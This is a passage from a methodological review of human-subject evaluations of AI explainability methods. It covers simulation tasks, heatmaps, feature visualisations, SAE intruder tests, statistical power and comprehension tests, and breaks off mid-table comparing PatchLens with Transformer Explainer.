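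Arora and colleagues consider this a stronger negative result than earlier ones, partly because linear models are considered easy to understand. But predicting a linear model's output requires adding up the weights of all the words in the review, not just some of them. The groups without explanations could also edit reviews and see how the model's output changed, so the experiment measures only what the highlights added beyond that.

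Explanations did help with the editing task. The most useful ones for BERT came from a linear model trained to imitate it on 13,700 other hotel reviews. Participants saw the linear model's word weights as highlights, along with the 20 words it associated most strongly with each class. In the test rounds, they flipped BERT's prediction on 31.6 per cent of reviews, compared with 12.4 per cent for the group without explanations. LIME and integrated gradients, which both highlight words in individual reviews, brought no improvement in the test rounds.

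The benefit for the linear model was less certain. In training, people who saw the weights flipped 36.7 per cent of predictions, compared with 8.2 per cent for people who did not. Once the highlights disappeared, the two groups flipped about the same share. The group that had seen the weights still reduced the model's confidence by about three points more. This difference is described as significant at the 5 per cent level in the paper's text, but the interval in its table runs from −0.2 to 6.0, which includes zero. Most of the gain in training therefore came from seeing the weights during the task.

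### Models small enough to calculate by hand

A reader can add up two weights much more easily than a hundred. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) varied the number of features in four online experiments with 3,800 people. The experiments used a linear model that estimated the prices of New York apartments. Some participants saw a version with two features, which added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot to a constant, while others saw one with eight. Within each group, half saw the formula and half saw only the predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments, with the same eight facts and predicted price for each, so only the presentation of the model differed.

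In the two experiments that tested simulation, people who saw the two-feature formula predicted the model's prices most accurately. Those who saw the eight-feature formula did worst, even though they had the most information about how the model worked. The researchers had not planned this last comparison, but the result appeared in both experiments.

The formula was on the screen while people predicted, so they could score well just by doing the arithmetic. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, object that multiplying a few numbers tells us little about how people understand modern models. But a pilot for the third experiment suggests that some people had learned the formula. When participants estimated an apartment's price before seeing the model's prediction, those with the two-feature formula came closer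 to that prediction than the other groups. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that they had learned the values of a bathroom and a square foot from earlier apartments.

People who were better at predicting the model's output did not make better decisions with it. On ordinary apartments, people with the clear two-feature model followed its predictions no more closely than people with the opaque eight-feature one. They would have been more accurate if they had used its predictions unchanged. The experiments also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model greatly overpriced because it added the same amount for every bathroom. In three of the four experiments, people who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not.

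One explanation is that people who have just calculated the model's inflated price may anchor on it when they estimate the true one. Another is that the formula distracts them from the odd number of bathrooms. The difference remained in the fourth experiment, which didn't ask participants to simulate the model, so anchoring on their own simulation can't be the whole explanation. The difference largely disappeared when a message pointed out the unusual layout, which supports the distraction explanation. In the third experiment, people priced every apartment before they saw the model, and seeing the formula did no harm.

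### When heatmaps help

People can't calculate an image classifier's output by hand, so to predict it they have to learn which parts of a picture matter and look for them in new pictures. Alqaraawi and colleagues tested how well people do this with a convolutional neural network, a common type of image model, that detected objects such as cats and horses. All 64 participants had a technical background. For each of 14 test images, they saw 12 similar images with the network's results, then predicted whether the network would detect the animal in the test image. Half of the participants also saw heatmaps, called saliency maps, for the 12 examples but not for the test image, so the maps couldn't reveal the answer.

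Participants who saw the maps predicted 60.7 per cent of the results correctly, compared with 55.1 per cent for those who did not, a difference that was just significant (p = 0.045). Showing the network's numerical scores for the examples had no significant effect.

The maps changed what people noticed more than how well they predicted. Participants listed the features they thought the network used. With maps, 83.9 per cent of the features they named were ones a map could highlight, such as ears or legs, compared with 54.6 per cent without. But on images the network got wrong, participants predicted its output correctly less than half the time, whether it missed an animal or detected one that wasn't there. They expected the network to be right 67.3 per cent of the time, but it was right on 6 of the 14 images.

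Alqaraawi and colleagues point out that a saliency map doesn't show how much an ear or a leg contributes to the score, or what would happen without it. It also can't highlight a general property such as contrast, and when the network misses an animal, the map may be almost blank. The study used only two kinds of animal, and it used images with middling scores because pilot participants had found high-scoring images easy and low-scoring ones nearly impossible.

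Colin and colleagues tested six heatmap methods on three tasks in which people predicted which of two labels a network would choose. They collected data from 1,150 people online and kept about 240 for each task. Each participant saw only one condition. Participants studied five images with the network's predictions, predicted its output for seven new images without explanations, and repeated this twice with new images. During the tests, they could look back at the examples they had studied. To check whether any map would help simply by making people pay more attention, one control group received maps of what tends to catch the eye in a picture, which were unrelated to the network.

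In the first task, a network told huskies from wolves using the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, another network distinguished two plant families by their leaves, which untrained people find very difficult. The third used two species of fox that a standard image classifier often confused. People's own knowledge might interfere in the dog and fox tasks, so half of the images shown in those tasks were ones the network had misclassified. The table gives average accuracy over the three tasks for the control conditions and three of the six methods.

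| | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Unrelated maps | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Saliency | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |

Grad-CAM had an uplift of about 21 points on the dogs, which Colin and colleagues report as a usefulness ratio of 1.34. Saliency, a basic method that scores each pixel by how strongly a small change in it would affect the output, had no significant effect on the dogs but was among the best methods on the leaves. SmoothGrad, which averages these scores over noisy copies of the image, was the only method that helped significantly on both. No method helped on the foxes.

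These differences don't seem to come from how faithful the maps were. Colin and colleagues measured faithfulness in a standard way, by deleting the pixels a map ranks highest and recording how far the network's score falls. Methods that scored well on this test were no more useful to people than the others, and some of the highest-scoring methods were among the least useful. The complexity of the maps didn't explain the failure on the foxes either.

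The researchers favour the explanation that heatmaps show people where to look but not what to look for. Once people know that the background matters, they can easily tell snow from grass. Learning that a fox's ears matter is less useful if the two species have similar ears and the map doesn't show whether the network responds to their shape, width or colour. The results support this explanation, since methods were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike, according to an automatic measure of visual similarity. But the experiment compared only three tasks, which also differed in other ways, so the hypothesis needs a direct test. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which presents the same experiment, suggests that people may need information that heatmaps can't provide.

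### Language models that explain themselves

Language models can explain their answers in words, which might tell people what to look for as well as where to look. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested this with 28 volunteers, all university students. Most used language models regularly, but only two said they knew explainable AI in depth. The model was GPT-4, which was already old by then, and the yes-or-no questions required some reasoning, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop.

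In the first phase, participants saw a question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and predicted how GPT-4 would answer the follow-up. In the second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its original answer, which was either step-by-step reasoning written before the answer or a justification written afterwards. The instructions told participants to predict what the model would answer even if they disagreed with it, and they couldn't decline to guess.

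The researchers made seven sets of follow-ups. Three came from different language models, and the other four each followed a fixed recipe: replacing an important term with a related one, changing a word such as "all" to "some", adding relevant facts to the question, or reversing an assumption behind it.

| Type of follow-up | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
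| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Reversed assumption | 36% | 40% |
| Added facts | 76% | 82% |
| Replaced term | 76% | 80% |
| "All" to "some" and similar changes | 82% | 84% |
| Overall | 61.4% | 63.4% |

The overall uplift was two percentage points, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. With 100 questions of each type, and if the answers were independent, the standard error of the overall difference would be about 2.6 points, which is larger than the uplift. The human results provide only weak support for Hong and Roth's conclusion that explanations help people. The language models they used as judges gained much more, but the two results aren't comparable because the judges could decline to answer, and the researchers counted this as an error.

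Participants also wrote how they had made each prediction. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also applied to the follow-up. For example, one explanation mentioned a programme that provides free or cheap lunches to eligible pupils, and a participant inferred that GPT-4 would say few pupils are guaranteed lunch. Explanations were less useful when the follow-up changed a condition they didn't mention. Sometimes a convincing detail led a participant to abandon a correct prediction. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this as a sign of how GPT-4 would judge police officers.

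The choice of follow-up questions has a large effect on the result. Without any explanation, accuracy ranged from 36 per cent on reversed assumptions to 82 per cent on changes such as "all" to "some". Many participants assumed that GPT-4 would give the same answer to a similar question, which was often correct and left explanations little room to help. Explanations raised accuracy by six points on the added-facts questions but lowered it by two on those written by GPT-3.5.

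### What a correct prediction shows

Researchers can grade simulation objectively by running the model and checking each prediction, so finding an explanation convincing doesn't by itself raise a participant's score. The test also works for any explanation people can study, from a heatmap to a paragraph of text, and for people with any level of expertise.

However, as the copying example showed, people can predict a model correctly while holding a false belief about how it works. They may also have no belief about it. The participants who expected GPT-4 to repeat its answer didn't need to know anything about its reasoning. Similarly, someone can know that a network labels snowy pictures "wolf" without knowing how it recognises snow. That missing knowledge matters little to someone who only wants to know when the classifier will fail, but it is a serious gap for a researcher trying to change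 the network's internal computation.

People can also understand part of how a model works and still predict its output poorly. Arora and colleagues' participants learned enough about which words influenced BERT to flip nearly a third of its predictions by editing the text, but they were no better than the control group at guessing its output. Exploiting one influence can be enough to flip a prediction, but guessing the output requires knowing how all the influences combine. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' participants could see the whole eight-feature formula, including each feature's weight, but had trouble doing the sum. A low score may therefore reflect difficulty with arithmetic or memory, and a calculator or a list of examples might raise it without improving the explanation.

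Researchers can reduce the first problem by choosing test inputs carefully. Suppose some people think the network relies on the animal in a photograph and others think it relies on the background. Shown a husky in snow, the first group will predict "husky" and the second will predict "wolf". Both groups will predict "wolf" for a wolf in snow, so that photograph can't distinguish them. To choose useful inputs, researchers have to anticipate the wrong theories that readers are likely to form.

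## Experiments that show the same finding in different formats

Readers can misread an accurate explanation because of how it is displayed. To isolate this cause, researchers show the same finding in two or more formats and measure what readers conclude. Suppose a loan model gives an applicant's postcode a score of −30. One group sees a bar of length 30, another sees the word "postcode" shaded in red, and both say how much the postcode counted. The score is the same in both formats, so if the researchers assigned people to the groups at random, any reliable difference between the groups' answers comes from the display.

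Few comparisons change the format while keeping the content the same. The six heatmap methods that Colin and colleagues tested highlighted different pixels, so their results don't separate the effect of the display from that of the content. Experiments that compare GAM charts with SHAP charts have the same problem, as do some that compare interactive displays with static ones.

### Coloured words and bars

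Word heatmaps shade each word of a text a deeper red the higher its score. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, tested whether people take in the scores that the colours represent. They showed 50 online workers 150 sentences each from English reviews and asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, how important one word in each sentence had been to the model.

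The researchers coloured each word by a random score rather than one from a model, and drew new scores for each participant, so long words were no redder than short ones on average. If people judged only by colour, a word's length would not affect its rating.

No single rating is correct for a given shade of red, so the researchers couldn't count errors. Instead, they fitted a model to the 7,500 ratings (minus a few outliers) to estimate how each property of a word or sentence affected its rating when the others stayed the same. The model was a version of a generalized additive model (GAM) that also allowed for differences between participants and between sentences.

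Colour had by far the strongest effect on the ratings, so people did use the heatmap, but other properties of the words also had an effect. Ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters and then fell. Schuff and colleagues suspect that the rise occurs because longer words have a larger coloured area. Words with strongly positive or negative meanings also got higher ratings, which suggests that people partly rated words by whether they themselves would have used them to judge the review. One participant gave a red full stop only a 3 because they couldn't see why it would matter.

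The researchers repeated the experiment with 25 German speakers, showing them German sentences and telling them that the model was checking facts. In a third experiment, with 60 people, they used English reviews again but computed the scores from a real model with integrated gradients. The table shows which properties had a significant effect on ratings of ordinary heatmaps.

| Property | English, random scores | German, random scores | English, real scores |
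|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sentence length | Yes | Yes | No |
| Number of sentences already rated | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rank of the word's colour within its sentence | Yes | No | Yes |
| Positive or negative meaning | Yes | Not tested | No |
| How common the word is | No | No | Yes |
| Position, capital letters, grammatical role | No | Yes | No |

Only word length mattered in all three experiments. Because the experiments tested so many properties, some of the effects that appeared only once may be due to chance. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) partly checked the results with sentences from Wikipedia, using both random and SHAP scores, and reproduced the effects of word length, capital letters, grammatical role and the number of sentences already rated.

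In the third experiment, each participant saw 50 sentences as ordinary heatmaps, 50 as bar charts above the words, and 50 as heatmaps with corrected colours. To correct the colours, the researchers used the results of the first experiment to predict which words people would overrate or underrate, then made the overrated words paler and the underrated words darker.

Bars removed the effect of word length almost completely. This supports the idea that the effect came from the coloured area, because the area for drawing a bar is the same for every word. But bars did not remove most of the other effects. Schuff and colleagues had expected them to stop people from judging a word relative to its neighbours, since a bar, unlike a shade of red, has a visible minimum and maximum, but the effect of rank remained.

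The corrected colours replaced the effect of word length with a different one. Schuff and colleagues credit the correction with removing the drift in ratings during the experiment, but this is less certain because the drift was not significant for ordinary heatmaps in that experiment.

These results are a reason to prefer bars where word length could distort how people read an explanation. However, the participants only rated importance. Bars might make those ratings more consistent without helping anyone predict the model's behavior or find a fault in it. People who work with heatmaps every day also might not make the same mistakes as online workers.

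### Pictures that explain a unit

A finding about an image network often concerns a single unit, here meaning one of the network's learned filters. A unit's activation for a picture is its average response over the whole picture. To show what a unit responds to, researchers can collect the photographs that activate it most. They can also make a synthetic image, called a feature visualisation, by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels to maximise the activation.

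Supporters of synthetic images argue that photographs contain too much. If a unit responds to dogs' eyes, its top photographs will also show dogs' faces, and a reader can't tell which of the two matters. A synthetic image should contain only what drives the unit. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether people do learn more from it. They used Inception V1, an image classifier that earlier researchers had studied with this technique, and a forced-choice task:

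1. The participant sees nine images that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it very weakly. These reference images are either all photographs or all synthetic.
2. Two new photographs appear in the middle of the screen. One comes from the top of the unit's range and the other from the bottom.
3. The participant picks the one that they think activates the unit strongly, and gives a confidence from 1 to 3.
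4. The screen shows the correct answer, and the next trial begins with another unit.

In the first experiment, ten people familiar with image networks completed 45 trials with photographs as reference images, 45 with synthetic images and 45 with none. They were right 92 per cent of the time with photographs, 82 per cent with synthetic images, and close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing with no reference images. When they answered correctly, they were also about 3.7 seconds faster and more often very confident with photographs than with synthetic images.

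A second experiment, with ten experts and 13 laypeople, varied the number of images. With a single strongly activating image, accuracy was 73 per cent for a photograph and 64 per cent for a synthetic image. With nine images from each extreme, accuracy rose to 91 per cent for photographs and 72 per cent for synthetic images, so the extra examples helped more with photographs. The 72 per cent was ten points lower than the score for synthetic images in the first experiment, which used the same layout but different people and mostly different units.

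The experts did no better than the laypeople. Using units from a published selection of especially clear ones also made little difference, which counts against the suspicion that researchers publish only unusually readable examples. Participants disagreed widely about how intuitive the synthetic images were, and some described them as exhausting.

One objection is that the photographs had an unfair advantage, since the new pictures were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people want to know how a network treats natural pictures, so a useful format has to help with those. This justifies the task, but the result doesn't show that participants had worked out what the unit detects, because they could do well by choosing the picture that looked more like the strongly activating examples. If those examples all showed dogs' faces, a participant could pick another dog without knowing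 whether the unit responded to the eyes.

### Predicting the effect of covering part of a picture

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a task that makes such matching less useful. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch covering part of it. They placed the patch where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the unit more. If the photograph shows a dog, for example, both copies show the same dog, so recognising a dog is not enough. If the unit responds to eyes, the right choice is the copy with visible eyes.

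The researchers tested five conditions with 50 online workers in each. Every worker completed 18 trials, one for each of 18 units, and saw only one kind of reference image:

| Reference images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Synthetic images | 67% |
| Photographs, a mixture of both kinds, or photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66–67% |

All four kinds of reference image helped a little, and none was clearly better than the others. Most surprisingly, the blurred photographs directly showed the region that mattered but gave no extra benefit. The two lead researchers also took the test and scored only one to six points higher than the workers, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the low scores.

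People could beat chance without knowing anything about the unit. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered scored 63 per cent, and so did a rule based only on the contrast of the covered area. The reference images added about four percentage points over those rules.

Zimmermann and colleagues also measured how often participants made the same choices, using Cohen's kappa. The values went up to 0.40, which the researchers describe as fairly low. Participants who saw synthetic images agreed relatively little. The researchers suggest that people are more used to photographs and so pick up the same cues from them.

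Photographs therefore didn't have the advantage on this task that they had in the earlier experiment, and synthetic images didn't have the advantage their supporters expected. But the patches had a fixed size and shape, so they often couldn't cover exactly the part of the image that mattered. Accuracy tended to be higher when the two patches had very different effects on the unit, so some of the low scores may reflect pairs with little difference to detect.

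### How many trials a comparison needs

Whether "no clear difference" means that two formats are equally good depends on the number of trials. If each answer is an independent event that is right with probability p, the number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution, and the variance of a single answer is p(1 − p). To compare formats with accuracies p₁ and p₂, a researcher needs approximately this many answers per format:

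n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. For Borowski and colleagues' 92 and 82 per cent, the variances add up to 0.0736 + 0.1476 = 0.2212, so n is 7.84 × 0.2212 / 0.01, or about 174. The table applies the formula to three comparisons.

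| Comparison | Accuracies | Answers needed per format | Answers collected per format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs and synthetic images, choosing between two photographs | 92% and 82% | 174 | 450 |
| Synthetic images and none, covered pictures | 67% and 60% | 740 | 900 |
| Synthetic images and the lowest-scoring alternative, covered pictures | 67% and 66% | 35,000 | 900 |

The required number grows with the inverse square of the difference, so halving the difference roughly quadruples it. With 900 answers per format, the 95 per cent interval for the last comparison runs from about three points in favour of the alternative to five points in favour of synthetic images. The experiment rules out a large advantage for synthetic images on this task, but not an advantage of a few points.

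These figures are too optimistic for experiments like these, because answers from the same person are not independent. If the correlation between any two of a participant's answers is 0.05, collecting 18 answers from each participant multiplies the required number by 1 + 17 × 0.05 = 1.85, which raises 740 to almost 1,400. A within-subjects design like Borowski and colleagues' offsets some of this increase. Adding a thousand workers who look at the same 18 units would give a precise result for those units but little information about others.

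### Are larger networks easier to read?

The forced-choice task can also compare networks while the format stays the same. One might expect larger networks to be easier to read, because they have more units, so each could specialise in one thing, and because networks trained on more data make decisions more like people's. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested this on nine networks in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023). The smallest was GoogLeNet (also called Inception V1), with 6.8 million parameters, and the largest had 89 million. The training sets ranged from about one million to 400 million pictures.

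The researchers picked 84 units at random from each network and collected answers from 30 people per unit. With photographs as reference images, people were about 80 per cent accurate for every network, and most differences between networks were not significant. The newest designs scored slightly below GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old. Photographs were more useful than synthetic images for all nine networks. The networks cover a narrow range of sizes by present standards. The researchers expect larger networks to give the same result, but this is an extrapolation.

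They then made the task harder for two of the networks. The reference images stayed the same, but the new photographs came from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations instead of the very top, with a matching change at the bottom. Only one photograph in a hundred activates a unit more strongly than this, but accuracy still fell sharply with photographs as reference images and came close to chance with synthetic ones. It fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. Units that were easy to interpret in the original task were not reliably easy in the harder ones.

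Moderately strong activations might reflect some other behaviour of the unit, which the top examples could not be expected to explain. If so, the activations might form separate clusters. Zimmermann and colleagues found that they tapered off smoothly, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't exclude it. The scores of 80 or 90 per cent therefore apply to the extremes of a unit's range, and people who study the top examples learn much less about its ordinary behaviour.

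### SAE features and the intruder test

People studying an SAE feature usually see the passages that activate it most strongly, a short label, or both. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes automated methods as the standard way to produce and score these explanations, so language models now often write and score them.

A label can score badly because it is poor or because the feature has no clear pattern to describe. An intruder test avoids this ambiguity by leaving out the label. Suppose a feature responds to complaints about late deliveries. The reader sees four passages that activate it and one that doesn't, in random order, and has to find the one that doesn't. If that passage praises a hotel, the choice is easy. For a feature whose four passages have nothing in common, the reader can only guess and will be right 20 per cent of the time.

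The idea comes from an older test in which people looked for an intruder in a list of words. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) adapts it to SAEs for SmolLM2, a small language model with 135 million parameters. This version is more demanding because the intruder must activate some other feature, which rules out passages that the SAE hardly responds to, and because the four genuine passages come from different levels of activation. The researchers divide these levels into ten bands and report accuracy for each, which shows whether a feature is clear only at its strongest activations, as many of the image units were.

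A score for one feature can also be high by luck. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies a protein model, counts a feature as interpretable if at least half of the answers are right. Features had between 24 and 54 trials each. With 24 trials and a 20 per cent chance of guessing correctly, the binomial probability of 12 or more correct answers is:

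P(X ≥ 12) = Σ C(24, k) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8²⁴⁻ᵏ, for k = 12 to 24

This comes to just under one in a thousand. The usual 5 per cent standard would be too lenient for a long list of features. About seven of the 141 features in this study would pass it by luck even if none had a pattern. In fact 61 passed it, far more than luck would produce, though a few may be false alarms.

In the SmolLM2 test, a language model receives the five passages as a numbered list and answers with a number. A high score shows that the passages have something in common that the model can detect. It doesn't show whether a person would detect it or describe it correctly, because the model might use a subtle regularity that people overlook or miss a meaning that people would recognise.

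Human scores would be informative only if reported with the number of readers and how much they agreed. Agreement needs to be read alongside accuracy, because two readers can agree on the wrong passage. Asking people to rate how clear a feature looks would take less work, but it would measure plausibility. Hase and Bansal's participants gave high ratings to explanations that barely helped them.

Researchers could also use the intruder test to compare the two formats directly. One group would study a feature's label and another its top passages, and both groups would then look for the intruder among five new passages. If the researchers expected accuracies of 70 and 60 per cent, they would need about 350 answers per format, by the formula above, before allowing for repeated answers from the same person.

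Cost is one reason to use automated judges. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated in 2023 that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with people would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. At the same price per unit, testing an SAE with 100,000 features would cost around $360,000. Zimmermann and colleagues released their human answers so that others could build automated measures and check them against people.

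A neuron or feature can get a perfect intruder score and still produce the interpretability illusion. For BERT's neuron 221, it would be easy to pick out a passage about football from four questions about the meaning of songs, but the neuron's top sentences in other datasets had nothing to do with songs. Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators found patterns as often for random directions as for neurons, so random directions might also do well in an intruder test. Including them as a control would show how much of a feature's score comes from the SAE and how much comes from the tendency of similar texts to have similar activations.

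### From one feature to a circuit

Researchers read features partly to understand circuits, the groups of connected features that together produce a behaviour. According to Barez and colleagues, the researchers who introduced the term treated networks as interpretable features connected by understandable algorithms. The experiments with image units tested people's reading of individual units but not of the connections between them.

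Small errors add up when a reader has to interpret many units. Suppose a reader either recognises what a unit responds to or guesses between two options. A reader with 92 per cent accuracy then recognises 84 per cent of units and guesses correctly on half of the remaining 16 per cent. If the errors are independent, the chance of recognising all ten units in a circuit is 0.84¹⁰, or about 17 per cent. At 82 per cent accuracy, a reader recognises 64 per cent of units, and the chance falls to about 1 per cent. Real readers might do better, because the neighbours of an unclear unit can suggest what it does, or worse, if one wrong label leads them to misread the next unit.

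Weak activations also make circuit diagrams harder to interpret. A diagram for one prompt contains the features active on that prompt, and many may be well below their maximum activation. Readers who know these features from their top examples face the same difficulty as participants in Zimmermann and colleagues' harder tasks, who studied the most extreme pictures and then had to judge less extreme ones.

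Good examples can also hide gaps in what a feature covers. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* lists feature splitting and feature absorption among the problems researchers have found when they make SAEs larger. In splitting, one broad feature breaks up into several narrow ones. In absorption, a feature does not activate on some cases that fit its description because a more specific feature activates instead. For example, a feature for European cities might activate on Rome and Madrid but not on Paris, which has its own feature. Its top passages would all be about European cities, and people would do well on an intruder test. But a reader who found the feature inactive in a circuit for a prompt about Paris could wrongly conclude that the model had not represented Paris as a European city.

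A reader who interprets every feature correctly still has to work out how the features combine. An output may require two features together, or either one may be enough, and their labels don't show which. An experimenter could test whether people understand this by showing them a circuit, switching off one of its features, and asking them to predict the new output. The task with covered pictures is a version of this test for a single unit, and the best formats raised accuracy on it from 60 to 67 per cent.

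## Comprehension tests and self-ratings

Simulation tests measure whether people can predict a model's behavior, but people can predict it correctly while holding false beliefs about how the model works. A comprehension test measures those beliefs more directly, usually with multiple-choice questions that people answer after using an explanation or a tool. Researchers often pair the test with self-ratings, in which people say how well they think they understood. Together, the two can identify people who misunderstood an explanation but feel confident, and who will probably act on the mistake instead of asking for help.

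### How to build a comprehension test

Lincroft and colleagues wrote a test for their evaluation of PatchLens, the browser tool that lets non-experts run the logit lens and activation patching. They started with nine learning objectives, which state what a newcomer should know about how language models produce text. One objective is to distinguish a model that sounds confident from one that is correct. They consulted two instructors and wrote 13 questions, one to three for each objective.

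In one item, a model answers a question and gives a coherent explanation when the user asks why. The correct option is that the explanation is newly generated text, predicted in the same way as any other answer. The wrong options are that it is a faithful trace of the model's internal steps, a simplified summary of its computation, or an entry from an internal log. People might well believe any of these, so researchers can use a wrong choice to identify a participant's misconception.

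The researcher also needs a scoring key. Each PatchLens item has four options and one correct answer, so someone who guesses on all 13 items will get 3.25 right on average. Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023), in *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, a study of LIME and SHAP, scored most of their questions by giving two points for a correct answer, taking one away for a wrong answer, and giving none for "I do not know". A participant who is right with probability p gains 3p − 1 points on average by answering, so answering raises the expected score only if p is above one third. The drawback is that one correct and two wrong answers give the same total as three "I do not know" answers.

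A test should also be reliable, meaning that a person's score doesn't depend much on luck or on the particular questions. A common estimate for right-or-wrong items is KR-20:

KR-20 = k / (k − 1) × [1 − Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / s²]

Here k is the number of items, pᵢ is the share of participants who answer item i correctly, and s² is the variance of the total scores. If the items measure related knowledge, people who get one right tend to get others right, which spreads out the total scores and raises KR-20 towards 1. If the answers to different items are unrelated, KR-20 is close to 0.

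The PatchLens test had a KR-20 of 0.756. From this figure, researchers can calculate the standard error of measurement, which is the typical distance between a person's score on one test and their average over many comparable tests:

standard error of measurement = s × √(1 − KR-20)

Lincroft and colleagues report a value of 1.53 items, which implies that s was about 3.1. Someone who would average 8 over many such tests will score between about 6.5 and 9.5 roughly two times out of three. The test can distinguish someone who knows very little from someone who knows most of the material, but it can't reliably rank two people whose scores differ by one or two items.

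Researchers can compare self-ratings with test scores to study calibration, which is how closely people's confidence matches their accuracy. They can check whether people who rate themselves higher also score higher, and whether each person gives higher ratings to the topics they scored better on. Readers need to know which parts they have understood to decide which of their conclusions to double-check.

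### Near-perfect scores with ELIA

Eidt and Feldhus (2026), in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, present a web application for people who are not interpretability specialists. The application has three pages for analysing OLMo-2, a seven-billion-parameter language model. One shows a heatmap of how much each input token influenced the output, another places the user's prompt on a three-dimensional map of tasks such as translation or naming capitals, and the third shows a circuit graph of the features active on the prompt. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a model that can process images, describes the charts in plain language.

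Eighteen computer science undergraduates, most with little or moderate experience of language models, spent about an hour on the study and answered three multiple-choice questions about each page. Novices got 95 per cent right on average, intermediate users 98 per cent and experts 100 per cent. The rank correlation between experience and score was 0.30, not statistically significant (p = 0.23). Eidt and Feldhus take the small gap and the lack of a significant correlation as signs that the system "reduced barriers to comprehension".

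The results don't support this conclusion, because the test was so easy that groups with very different levels of understanding could get almost the same score. Novices averaged 95 per cent on the nine questions, which is less than half a mistake each. Experts could not have beaten them by more than half a question, however much better they understood the charts. All 18 students together gave fewer than ten wrong answers out of 162.

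The sample was also too small to detect any but a large correlation. For n participants, the smallest correlation that a study has an 80 per cent chance of detecting is approximately:

r = tanh(2.8 / √(n − 3))

With 18 people, the smallest correlation a study can reliably detect is about 0.62. The observed correlation of 0.30 has a 95 per cent interval from about −0.2 to 0.7, so the true relationship could be strong or absent. Reliably detecting a correlation of 0.30 would take about 85 people.

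Even a correlation of exactly zero would not show that the generated explanations helped. Eidt and Feldhus describe no group that saw the charts without the explanations and no test before the session, so the students might have done just as well with the charts alone, or with what they already knew. According to the interviews, they also often relied on the facilitator for context. If the explanations lower barriers, they should raise novices' scores more than experts'. To check this, researchers would need to test novices and experts with and without the explanations, using questions that novices often get wrong without help.

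If a researcher writes the scoring key from the explanation instead of the underlying analysis, a student who repeats a false claim from the explanation will get a point for it. Eidt and Feldhus ran an automated check of the factual claims in the generated explanations, and about 11 per cent of the claims about heatmaps failed it.

The students' ratings varied more than their test scores. Their median rating was 5 out of 5 for the clarity of the three-dimensional map and 3 for the heatmap's ease of use. Almost everyone answered almost every test question correctly, so the test can't show whether students understood the map better than the heatmap or just liked it more.

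### PatchLens and Transformer Explainer

Before designing PatchLens, Lincroft and colleagues ran a workshop with 13 philosophy graduate students who had no background in machine-learning research. The students applied the logit lens to Llama-3.1-8B in a notebook of text and runnable code. Ten said they were slightly or not at all familiar with heatmaps, the usual format for logit lens results, and several asked for a more direct display of the tokens.

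Nine of the ten students who completed the exercise found something potentially interesting using their own prompts. One tested for gender stereotypes with the prompt "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". Several layers ranked "steward" highly before the model finally predicted "co", presumably the start of "copilot", but the student didn't know how to draw firm conclusions from this about the model's general behaviour. The students could pose questions and write single prompts, but they struggled to design experiments to test whether a result was general.

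PatchLens therefore displays tokens in a grid and guides users through a series of experiments. Lincroft and colleagues compared it with Transformer Explainer, an interactive tool by Cho and colleagues that shows how the parts of GPT-2, a small language model, process a sentence. Lincroft and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which people who used Transformer Explainer answered conceptual questions more accurately than people who used blog posts or videos.

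The 61 participants came from an online recruitment service and had no formal background in AI. The researchers randomly assigned 32 of them to PatchLens and 29 to Transformer Explainer. After using their assigned tool, participants took the 13-item test and then rated, from 1 to 5, how well they could explain each of the nine objectives.

| | PatchLens | Transformer Explainer | Difference (95% interval) |
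|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 | −1.22 (−2.78 to 0.34) |
| Average self-rating | 3.45 | 3.30 | +0.16 (−0.33 to 0.65) |
| People who wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 of 32 | 1 of 29 | |
| Median mental demand, from 0 to 10 | 7 | 8 | |

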